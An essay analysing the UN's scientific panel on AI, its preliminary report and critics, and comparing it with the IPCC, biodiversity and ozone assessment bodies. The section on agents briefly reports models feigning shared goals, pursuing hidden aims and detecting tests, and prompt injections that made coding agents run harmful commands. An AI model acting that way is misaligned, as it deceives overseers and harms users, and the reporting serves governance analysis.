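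The resolution's funding and disclosure rules have gaps. Donors' contributions must be public, but the resolution does not require members' interests to be made public. It also does not prevent an AI company from donating.

The continuation clause may matter more than it appears to. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the review is due in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page says that the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Governments cannot edit that report, but its authors will know that the same governments will soon decide the Panel's future.

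### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel during a five-week open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments had agreed without a vote to create the Panel, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the 40 proposed members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

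The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technology. The complaint about regulation is weak because the Panel cannot make or recommend rules. Whether the UN should assess AI at all is a political question, and almost no other country sided with the United States on it. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless sit on the Panel.

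Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

The resolution had left all of this open. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on its administration and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text and left the Panel's members to write their own rules.

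Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of the technology industry. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The limit of two people per affiliation restricts each company but not the industry as a whole. Excluding industry researchers altogether, however, would have deprived the Panel of much of the expertise on frontier models, which is inside these companies.

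### How the Panel wrote its first report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They had about three months to produce a report. They held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 online meetings.

Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine officials from UN bodies acted as rapporteurs. The editors answered to the Panel on content. Amandeep Singh Gill's technology office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke writes that governments had not wanted that office to do this and had intended the UN's role to be administrative. The United Nations maintains that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. That rules out a formal veto, but the staff who help the Panel's 40 busy members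 write quickly could still influence the work.

The Panel describes the July report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of that consultation is still to come. The Safety Report went through several rounds of outside comments before publication. For now, this is a reason to give the Safety Report somewhat more weight where the two disagree on a technical point, unless newer evidence explains the difference.

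The Panel says its report represents a "broad consensus" of its members. No member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". It does not say how many members must support a finding or what happens to dissenting views. A reader cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular sentence or only a much smaller majority.

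Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that this smooths over disputes the Panel is supposed to document. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, set out competing views and state its confidence in each finding. The Panel does present conflicting research in places. For example, it reports that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. But these are disagreements between studies, and it would also be useful to know how the 40 members divide on loss of control, where the experts themselves disagree.

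### Agents, safeguards and gaps in the evidence

The preliminary report covers seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

The Panel's scope is much broader than the Safety Report's and includes benefits. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and the screening worked because a network of clinics could treat those who needed care. The Panel also covers failures that a report on frontier risks might overlook. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

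The most important findings for AI safety concern agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls agents a "governance step change", because existing institutions oversee software that produces an answer for a person to use, whereas an agent takes actions itself. Current oversight cannot reliably catch a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, pursues others in secret or recognises when it is being tested. By planting hidden instructions in material that popular coding agents read, attackers also got them to run harmful commands, with success rates as high as 84%. When several agents interact, they can fail in ways that tests of a single agent will not reveal.

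The Panel connects agents to the speed of AI research. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The Panel considers these results a lower bound because models have improved since. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, which would make AI harder to control.

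A common response is to require human oversight. The Panel found that this requirement is not yet measurable and lacks clear expectations about when a person should intervene, whether the action can be undone and who is accountable. Adding a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome. A company could meet a loosely worded rule by paying someone to approve everything without checking it. The Panel would instead assign people to decisions that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context, and to work that no automatic check can verify.

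The Panel warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Tucker and colleagues think this undervalues laws already in operation, including the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. Their criticism of the emphasis is fair, but a law can be in force for years without anyone knowing whether it has reduced harm. The Panel has not shown that existing laws fail either, because it lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among the gaps in the evidence.

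The list gives six other examples of areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much it helps people outside government to misuse chemistry and biology
- its use of energy, water and minerals
- the effects of its global supply chain
- its long-term effects on individuals and societies

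The list omits loss of control, although the report elsewhere calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. The omission may mean little, since the list is only illustrative, but a government planning its research budget would want to know what evidence could settle the question of loss of control.

The co-chairs put the message more bluntly at the launch. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This follows closely from the report. Ressa's statement that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" is more of a political judgement.

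Annual reports on AI go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. The Panel also reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

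The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses thematic briefs to keep up with developments. On 21 September it published one on the Hugging Face break-in. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises that brief. According to Oweke, briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so they are faster but somewhat less reliable. In October, Tucker and colleagues asked why the Panel had chosen this incident, and complained again that the Panel was not open about how it works.

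### The definition of AI and developers' responsibility

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the report's first chapter, which defines AI. Salvaggio compares the definition with earlier ones and finds that references to people have gradually disappeared. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote of systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The Panel describes "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither a designer nor an objective.

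The Panel's wording matters because governments without their own AI researchers may copy it into law. Salvaggio's best example is a sentence in which chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. The sentence attributes a motive to the chatbots and omits the companies that made them. Those companies trained the chatbots on people's ratings, which tend to favour flattering answers, and their executives chose to release them.

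The report partly answers this criticism. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and attributes it to choices in development and deployment. It observes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, and warns that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for developers' responsibility. Salvaggio approvingly quotes a similar line about design decisions, but thinks that much of the report undermines it. The Panel discusses companies' choices so often that "erases" is too strong. The definition is still careless, and the Panel could fix it by adding a few words about who builds AI systems and sets their objectives.

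Salvaggio is less convincing about deception. Salvaggio argues that a model does not lie but continues text in a way that people read as a lie, and that developers are responsible because they built it to do so. That may be a fair description of how a language model works, but engineers still need a word for behaviour that misleads a tester and that no developer asked for. Calling it "deception" does not excuse anyone. A court can hold a carmaker liable for a fault its engineers never intended, and legislators could make AI developers liable in the same way.

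Salvaggio attributes the definition partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that warnings about this risk work as free advertising for the industry. Salvaggio gives no evidence that Bengio drafted the definition, and the advertising argument has little bearing on whether the warnings are true.

### Money, interests and evidence from developers

The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests. They complain that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust, but stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured it.

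The UN requires Panel members to disclose any interest that could create a conflict. This protects the Panel only if someone examines the disclosures and acts on them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations in a similar way, and to have a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. They also propose pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea of one.

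The issue became more pressing in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A financial tie does not prove that a donor changed a finding, but the Panel could have disclosed any such ties itself in July.

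Tucker and colleagues also note that the Panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though the Panel warns that developers largely design their own safety tests. The criticism applies most clearly to the passage on Anthropic's Mythos model, which draws on Anthropic's own account of the software flaws the model found. It applies less to the figures on how long agents can work, which come from METR, an independent evaluation group. The Panel has little alternative, since it can review only existing research and outsiders often cannot test an unreleased model, but it could mark which figures a developer produced about its own product.

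### Duplication

The United Nations says the Panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses, and contrasts its continuing work with one-off reports. The claim is awkward because Bengio's team had already published an interim report and two full editions of the Safety Report before the Panel first met.

The difference in membership is a better argument for having two assessments. Any UN member state could vote on the Panel's experts, and its 40 members include people from Cabo Verde, Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Safety Report's writers come mostly from universities and research groups in North America and Europe. The report's narrower scope in 2026 also reduced its overlap with the Panel's work, and Bengio and colleagues say they intended it to complement the Panel.

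Even so, both assessments cover AI's capabilities, cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate groups. The Panel cites the Safety Report for the finding that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the evidence dilemma. Besides Bengio, Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir also worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. A legislator who finds the same conclusion in both should check the studies behind it before treating it as independently confirmed.

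Keeping both assessments provides some insurance against losing one. The General Assembly could close the Panel after the 2027 review, and a British government could stop funding the Safety Report. But the world may not have enough independent experts to write both well every year.

### Bengio's leading role in both

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the Panel, and has taken a public position on policy by signing the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but want the Panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

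Kahl raises a narrower concern about Britain. Bengio chairs a report that the British government commissioned, and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research-funding programme that AISI runs. The programme also funds a project he leads at LawZero, the nonprofit he co-leads. Kahl accepts that governments should seek out the most distinguished experts and that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown who reviews the roles together. Without the records of the Alignment Project's funding decision, it is impossible to say whether Bengio's seat on the board gave LawZero any advantage.

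There are good reasons for choosing him. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that modern AI depends on, and the Panel's members elected him. On the Panel, he shares the post with Ressa and needs broad agreement from 38 other people. He has more influence on the Safety Report because he is ultimately responsible for its text.

The overlap makes both assessments easier to attack. A government that dislikes their conclusions can attribute them to one man's opinions, no matter how many experts contributed. Britain could reduce this problem by appointing a different chair for the next Safety Report, and the Panel could publish its members' interests without waiting for a new resolution.

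## Comparison with the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels

Both AI assessments inform governments without telling them what to do, a rule that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) made familiar. The IPCC's most unusual practice is to have governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The international biodiversity panel copied this practice, but neither AI assessment did. The panels that assess damage to the ozone layer differ in that they report to the countries in a treaty and take many of their experts from industry.

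### How the IPCC makes a finding

The IPCC was founded in 1988 and has 195 member governments. It reviews existing work and does no research of its own. Its authors, most of them unpaid, work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it (mitigation). A synthesis report then combines the groups' findings.

Governments influence IPCC reports before anyone starts writing. Under the panel's rules (IPCC, 2018), they help nominate people for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. They then decide whether to produce the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget.

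Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, a committee of elected scientists, makes the final choice and can add experts whom nobody nominated. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and genders, and a mixture of new and returning authors.

Reviewers then comment in three rounds. Experts get at least six weeks with the first draft, experts and governments get at least eight weeks with the second, and governments comment once more on the summary. The authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, the most recent full assessment had 782 authors, drew on 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and received almost 200,000 comments. Publishing the replies is a simple way to show whether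 a reviewer with an interest in the outcome got the wording changed. The International AI Safety Report could do the same with comments from the AI companies that review its drafts.

IPCC authors must also state how sure they are, using terms with fixed meanings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence. Where they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The 2021 report on physical science gave 0.8 to 1.3°C as the "likely" range of warming that humans had caused by the 2010s, so a minister reading it knows that the authors saw at least a 66% chance that the true figure lay in that range. The UN Panel's phrase "broad consensus" is much less informative.

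The last stage is the approval of the Summary for Policymakers. Delegates and scientists go through it for about a week, often working through the night towards the end, as Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes. They decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse any change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The chapters run to thousands of pages, and governments "accept" them without negotiating the text. After acceptance, authors may still alter a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they have to list those changes in writing.

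In September 2013, the authors wanted the summary to include the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among those opposed. One complaint was that a figure linking temperature to carbon dioxide ignored the other greenhouse gases. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the concept developed, the authors had expected this resistance from review comments and rumours, and had prepared their chapter for it. Governments did approve the carbon budget, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

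### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) began work in 2012 and has about 150 member governments. Its procedure is close to the IPCC's, with expert and government review, set terms for expressing confidence, and line-by-line approval of summaries. Its best-known report, the 2019 global assessment, took 145 authors three years to write and estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction.

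IPBES differs from the IPCC mainly in what it counts as knowledge and in how it chooses subjects. Its assessments draw on published science and on what indigenous peoples and local communities know about the places where they live. It also takes requests made under environmental treaties and suggestions from outside organisations, and has produced separate assessments of narrow subjects such as pollination.

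Before its first assessments, IPBES agreed a conceptual framework, a diagram of how nature and people affect each other. The diagram groups terms from different vocabularies in the same box, such as economists' "ecosystem services" and the term others use, "nature's gifts". AI assessors could use something similar for loss of control, which the Safety Report and the UN Panel define differently.

### The ozone panels

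In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase down chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. There are now three panels, which cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and technology and economics.

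The parties to the Montreal Protocol choose what to ask its assessment panels and negotiate how to respond, but they do not negotiate the wording of the panels' answers. For chemicals already under the treaty, the parties can tighten the limits by an "adjustment", which binds every party without further ratification. In 1990, after the first assessments, they replaced a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. No AI assessment has a comparable process for turning findings into rules.

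The technology panel and its committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, as well as academics and officials. They know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator and what it costs. Fire-protection specialists, for example, knew that a lot of halon, a gas used in extinguishers, escaped during tests and training rather than in fires, so users could cut emissions quickly by changing how they tested and trained.

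People with this knowledge often have a financial interest in the answer. The treaty's secretariat publishes the technology experts' disclosures of interest, and critics have asked the UN Panel to do the same for its own members.

The panel also gets information through exemptions. A government that wants to keep using a banned chemical for an essential purpose must apply with evidence that no suitable alternative exists, and the technology panel assesses the application. A company that needs the exemption has a good reason to share data it would otherwise withhold. The safety case that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed for frontier AI relies on the same incentive.

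### The five bodies compared

| | IPCC | IPBES | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate change, its impacts and possible responses | Assess biodiversity and what people gain from nature | Inform the parties' reviews of the Montreal Protocol's controls | Review evidence on frontier AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards | Review evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
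| Membership | 195 governments; elected scientists choose the authors | About 150 governments; a standing expert group chooses the authors | Scientists and technical experts, many of the latter from industry | Over 100 experts, under a chair whom Britain chose | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Government approval | Line by line, for summaries | Line by line, for summaries | None for the text; governments negotiate the response | None | None |
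| Length of cycle | Five to nine years between full assessments | Three years to write the 2019 global assessment | Four years, with technology reports every year | About one year | One year, with briefs in between |
| Access to private data | No special access | No special access | Through industry members and applications for exemptions | No special access; developers comment on drafts | No special access |
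| Link to a treaty | Informs the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement | Informs the Convention on Biological Diversity | The treaty requires the assessments | None | None |
| Budget | Voluntary contributions from governments; only a partial budget for 2027 | Voluntary contributions | Treaty funds support the secretariat and experts from poorer countries; employers or governments support most others | Mainly Britain | Existing UN resources and donations; amounts not published |

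Governments do not edit the AI bodies' text, so in this respect the bodies resemble the ozone panels more than the IPCC. But the AI bodies lack the treaty that makes governments respond to the ozone panels.

### The speed problem in numbers

The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. For the current cycle, which began in July 2023, governments have agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029. That pace suits a subject whose main quantities change slowly, but AI changes faster. As a rough measure, the study cited by the UN Panel found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months.

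The number of doublings in a cycle is its length in months divided by the doubling time, and the growth factor is two raised to that number. A year contains about 1.7 doublings (12 ÷ 7) at the slower rate and 3 (12 ÷ 4) at the faster one.

| Time that passes | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (the UN Panel's time to write its first report) | 0.4 to 0.75 | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
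| One year (the AI assessments) | 1.7 to 3 | 3.3 to 8 times |
| Four years (the ozone panels) | 6.9 to 12 | About 116 to 4,100 times |
| Six years (a typical IPCC cycle) | 10.3 to 18 | About 1,250 to 262,000 times |

One year of such growth from the half-hour coding tasks in the February Safety Report would lead to tasks that take a person between 1.6 and 4 hours. After six years, the tasks would take between four months and more than 60 years of full-time work.

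This is an illustration, not a forecast. The trend comes from certain software tasks and may speed up or stop, and nobody knows what a 60-year task would look like. The width of the range matters more than either end, because someone starting a six-year assessment cannot know, to within a factor of 200, how capable the systems will be when governments read it.

The IPCC's rules would cause problems for an AI panel even if its assessment cycle were short. The minimum review periods add up to 22 weeks, or about five months, unless governments agree to shorten them. At the rates in the study, task length would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 in that time.

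Some aspects of AI change more slowly. Evidence from two years ago can still be useful for judging whether human oversight catches errors, whether a reporting law reduces harm and how companies decide to release a model. It would make sense to publish capability measurements in short, frequent briefs and keep the slower, heavily reviewed report for subjects like these. The UN Panel's combination of annual reports and thematic briefs could develop in that direction.

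### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018 Canada and France announced an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, whose working groups published expert reports but never acquired the IPCC's standing. The idea returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for an AI counterpart to the IPCC in a speech that September. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed a panel led by scientists that would tell governments what AI could do and how it was likely to develop.

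Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also cited the IPCC when he proposed a global expert panel a few days before the Bletchley summit. His proposal led to the Safety Report, which kept the IPCC's system of international nominations but left the writers in charge of the text.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, was the most careful of that year's proposals. The 11 authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They described four possible institutions, some of which drew on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN. The one closest to the IPCC was a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks. They thought this could be a first step towards collective action, because some risks might require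 governments to act before any harm appeared.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, so the Commission might have to hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a conceptual framework, as IPBES had done. It would also need to shield its scientists from governments with interests to protect. They suggested broad geographical representation in the bodies that take decisions and a majority of scientists in the working groups, but warned that a more representative body might find it harder to reach meaningful agreement. They concluded that the aim was worthwhile but that a politically representative Commission might fail to achieve it, and that lighter advisory panels with less political authority might cope better with the pace of change. The UN Panel is an attempt to combine the two approaches, with members from every region and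 a text that governments cannot change.

Two years later, Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguished between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. Bommasani argued that the Safety Report synthesises evidence well but that nobody forms the consensus, and wanted NeurIPS to lead in doing so. NeurIPS is the largest and most prestigious academic conference on AI, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN Panel existed and added only a footnote about it, saying that its function was unclear and that American hostility might put it at risk.

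Under the proposal, NeurIPS could start small by setting up a year-round working group, inviting papers that survey expert opinion or reconcile conflicting results, and holding debates, with researchers surveyed before and after. The suggested topics are technical questions that laws already depend on. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires some developers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether the amount of computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

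Some researchers would object, as Bommasani expects, that a scientific conference has no business in politics. The answer is that NeurIPS would only choose sound tests, which is a scientific matter, and would not decide whether to regulate. This distinction is reasonable, though companies with a product to sell will care which test becomes the standard. NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and industry researchers help lead it. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest as it does in peer review. However, peer review mostly deals with conflicts between individuals, and here a whole industry would share an interest. NeurIPS looks promising as a place to find out what researchers think, but governments outside the few countries that dominate AI research would have less reason to trust it as a substitute for an international panel.

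### Do experts agree enough?

The IPCC now describes human influence on the climate as unequivocal, while AI researchers are far from agreeing about the risk of losing control of AI systems. If a panel needs scientific agreement before it can start, it is too early to set one up for AI.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that the warming observed so far might be largely natural, and that clear detection of the human effect was probably at least a decade away. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, in 2007 very likely, and in 2013 extremely likely. This fixed set of terms let governments see the evidence getting stronger. An AI panel that used similar terms from the start would at least record whether experts were moving towards agreement.

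Climate scientists had the advantage of a shared physical theory and decades of measurements, and could test their models against both. Ho and colleagues worried that an AI panel would have nothing comparable to protect it from political interests. AI research is plentiful, with NeurIPS alone receiving more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, but few of those papers can show how a future system would behave outside a laboratory.

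Seeking consensus can also lead a panel to understate extreme risks. Bommasani, whose account of the IPCC is mostly admiring, acknowledges the criticism that its reports favour quantified expected outcomes, because scientists can agree on those, and so play down extreme possibilities. The standard example is the 2007 projection that seas would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to model, and a hurried reader could take 59 cm for the worst case. Loss of control over AI also combines potentially enormous harm with little agreement on the odds. An AI panel that published only what all its members accepted would probably say least about this risk, even though many governments want to understand it more than any other.

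### Evidence that companies hold

The largest difference between climate science and AI is who can get the evidence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only a developer and those it lets in can examine its unreleased model. Copying the IPCC's procedures would not give outside researchers that access.

The IPCC can use reports from industry and governments as well as academic papers, and the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* says that industry and government reports can be crucial. It can also use unpublished work, but only if experts and reviewers can see it. A confidential safety test would therefore qualify only if the developer agreed to show it to them. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude some of the best evidence on frontier AI.

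The ozone panels are the better model for getting information from companies. Their technology experts bring knowledge from inside companies, and the exemption system gives companies a reason to share data. Neither arrangement would automatically work for AI. A technology company's employee who sits on the UN Panel cannot simply publish the employer's test results. An exemption is worth applying for only where a rule forbids something, so until a government restricts frontier models, developers have nothing comparable to gain by sharing their data with a panel.

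### Rivalry between states

AI also resembles ozone-depleting chemicals in that a few companies in a few countries dominate production. This helped the ozone negotiators in the 1980s, because a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and several of them could expect to sell the replacements. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell if governments restrict their strongest models. CFCs also had little military value, whereas the US and Chinese governments treat AI as a source of national power.

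States' disputes over climate are mostly about who should cut emissions and who should pay. Climate measurements give no country an advantage, whereas a precise account of what an AI model can do in a cyberattack might. The UN Panel avoids part of this problem because its mandate excludes military AI, but that also leaves out some of what governments most fear about each other.

Including a country in an international panel does not guarantee its government's support. The UN Panel has two American members, but the United States did not vote for it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and IPBES, despite their long records and the US role in approving their reports. American scientists can still contribute to all three bodies. An assessment can continue without a major government, but it is then less likely to change what that government does.

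### What government approval adds, and what it costs

Defenders of line-by-line approval think it commits governments to accepting a scientific report. The IPCC (2024) says that endorsement by governments underpins a report's authority. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, describes how sentences from the summaries reach ministers' speeches, news coverage and UN reports, and through them the negotiations. Because every delegation has agreed to the text, negotiators at the climate talks are not supposed to reopen it. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, adds that the IPCC's fifth assessment has been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goals.

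The carbon budget supports the view that government approval gives the IPCC's findings influence. Three powerful governments disliked it, but the scientists had the evidence, and those governments could not easily dismiss the finding once they had approved it. It is less clear how much of the IPCC's influence comes from approval and how much from the quality of the science. The ozone panels suggest that approval is not essential, since governments repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol based on reports they had not edited. A government's approval also does not mean that its country's legislators understand the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that both the public and members of the UK Parliament underestimated the urgency of climate action, even though Britain had approved the IPCC's summaries.

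Critics say that government approval weakens the findings. At the session on the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear in the summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Since the authors can block false statements, governments influence the summary mainly by keeping true ones out. The underlying chapters remain unchanged, but far fewer people read them than read the summary.

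Governments are only partly responsible for the blandness. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, suggests that repeated rounds of criticism, including from other scientists, make writers avoid clear statements. The AI assessments could have this problem even without government approval. A long process can also miss mistakes. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts how the IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that Himalayan glaciers would disappear within about 25 years. The error was in a chapter, and governments do not check chapters line by line.

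The charge that governments slow the IPCC's work has become much stronger since 2024, because they have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the working groups' next reports should appear. Some governments want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", at which the Paris Agreement's members review their collective progress. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the case for waiting, which is that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would leave them less than three years, and that scientific reports should not have to fit a political calendar. A Pacific island envoy called the delay a "travesty".

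Negotiators have spent nearly three years arguing over a much shorter difference in timing. In October, they had four options. The mitigation report would appear in September 2028 under one of the earliest and ten months later, in July 2029, under the latest.

The dispute then spread to the budget, because some governments rejected proposals that seemed to favour one timetable. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, said that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. An online meeting in early December produced a partial budget for 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Governments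 have put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

This delay comes from governments' control of the schedule and the budget, not from line-by-line approval. Governments could use the same control against a panel whose text they never see. The UN Panel's schedule is safer because its resolution requires an annual report, but its budget is vulnerable because it relies partly on donations and the General Assembly will soon review whether the panel should continue.

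For AI, the case for government approval looks weak at present. Approval mainly spares negotiators from arguing about the science again, and there is no AI treaty for them to negotiate under. It would also add months of delay in a field where a year-old measurement may be wrong by a factor of eight. If governments do agree a treaty on AI, they could follow the ozone model, in which the parties set the questions and the date, and the experts decide how to word the answers.

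## What an inquiry or scientific panel would need to cover

A study of advanced AI has seven questions to answer, and their order matters. A government needs to know what the systems can do before it can judge how likely a disaster is, and it needs to decide how much risk to accept before it can say when to stop a model.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Who is better placed to answer |
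|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What can the systems do? | Test results, including for unreleased models, and records of real use | Mostly developers; AISI and independent evaluators have some | Scientific panel |
| 2. How could they cause severe harm? | A step-by-step account of each route to harm, checked against incidents | Researchers, developers and intelligence agencies | Scientific panel, except for secret evidence |
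| 3. How likely is that, and who disagrees? | Forecasts, with the reasons behind them | Researchers and forecasters | Scientific panel |
| 4. Do present safeguards work? | Records of attempts to break them | Developers, and the outsiders they admit | Scientific panel |
| 5. What happens inside companies before release? | Logs, risk assessments, messages and testimony | Developers and their staff | Parliament or statutory inquiry |
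| 6. What level of risk is acceptable? | Costs, benefits, public opinion and practice in other industries | The public, economists and regulators | Parliament |
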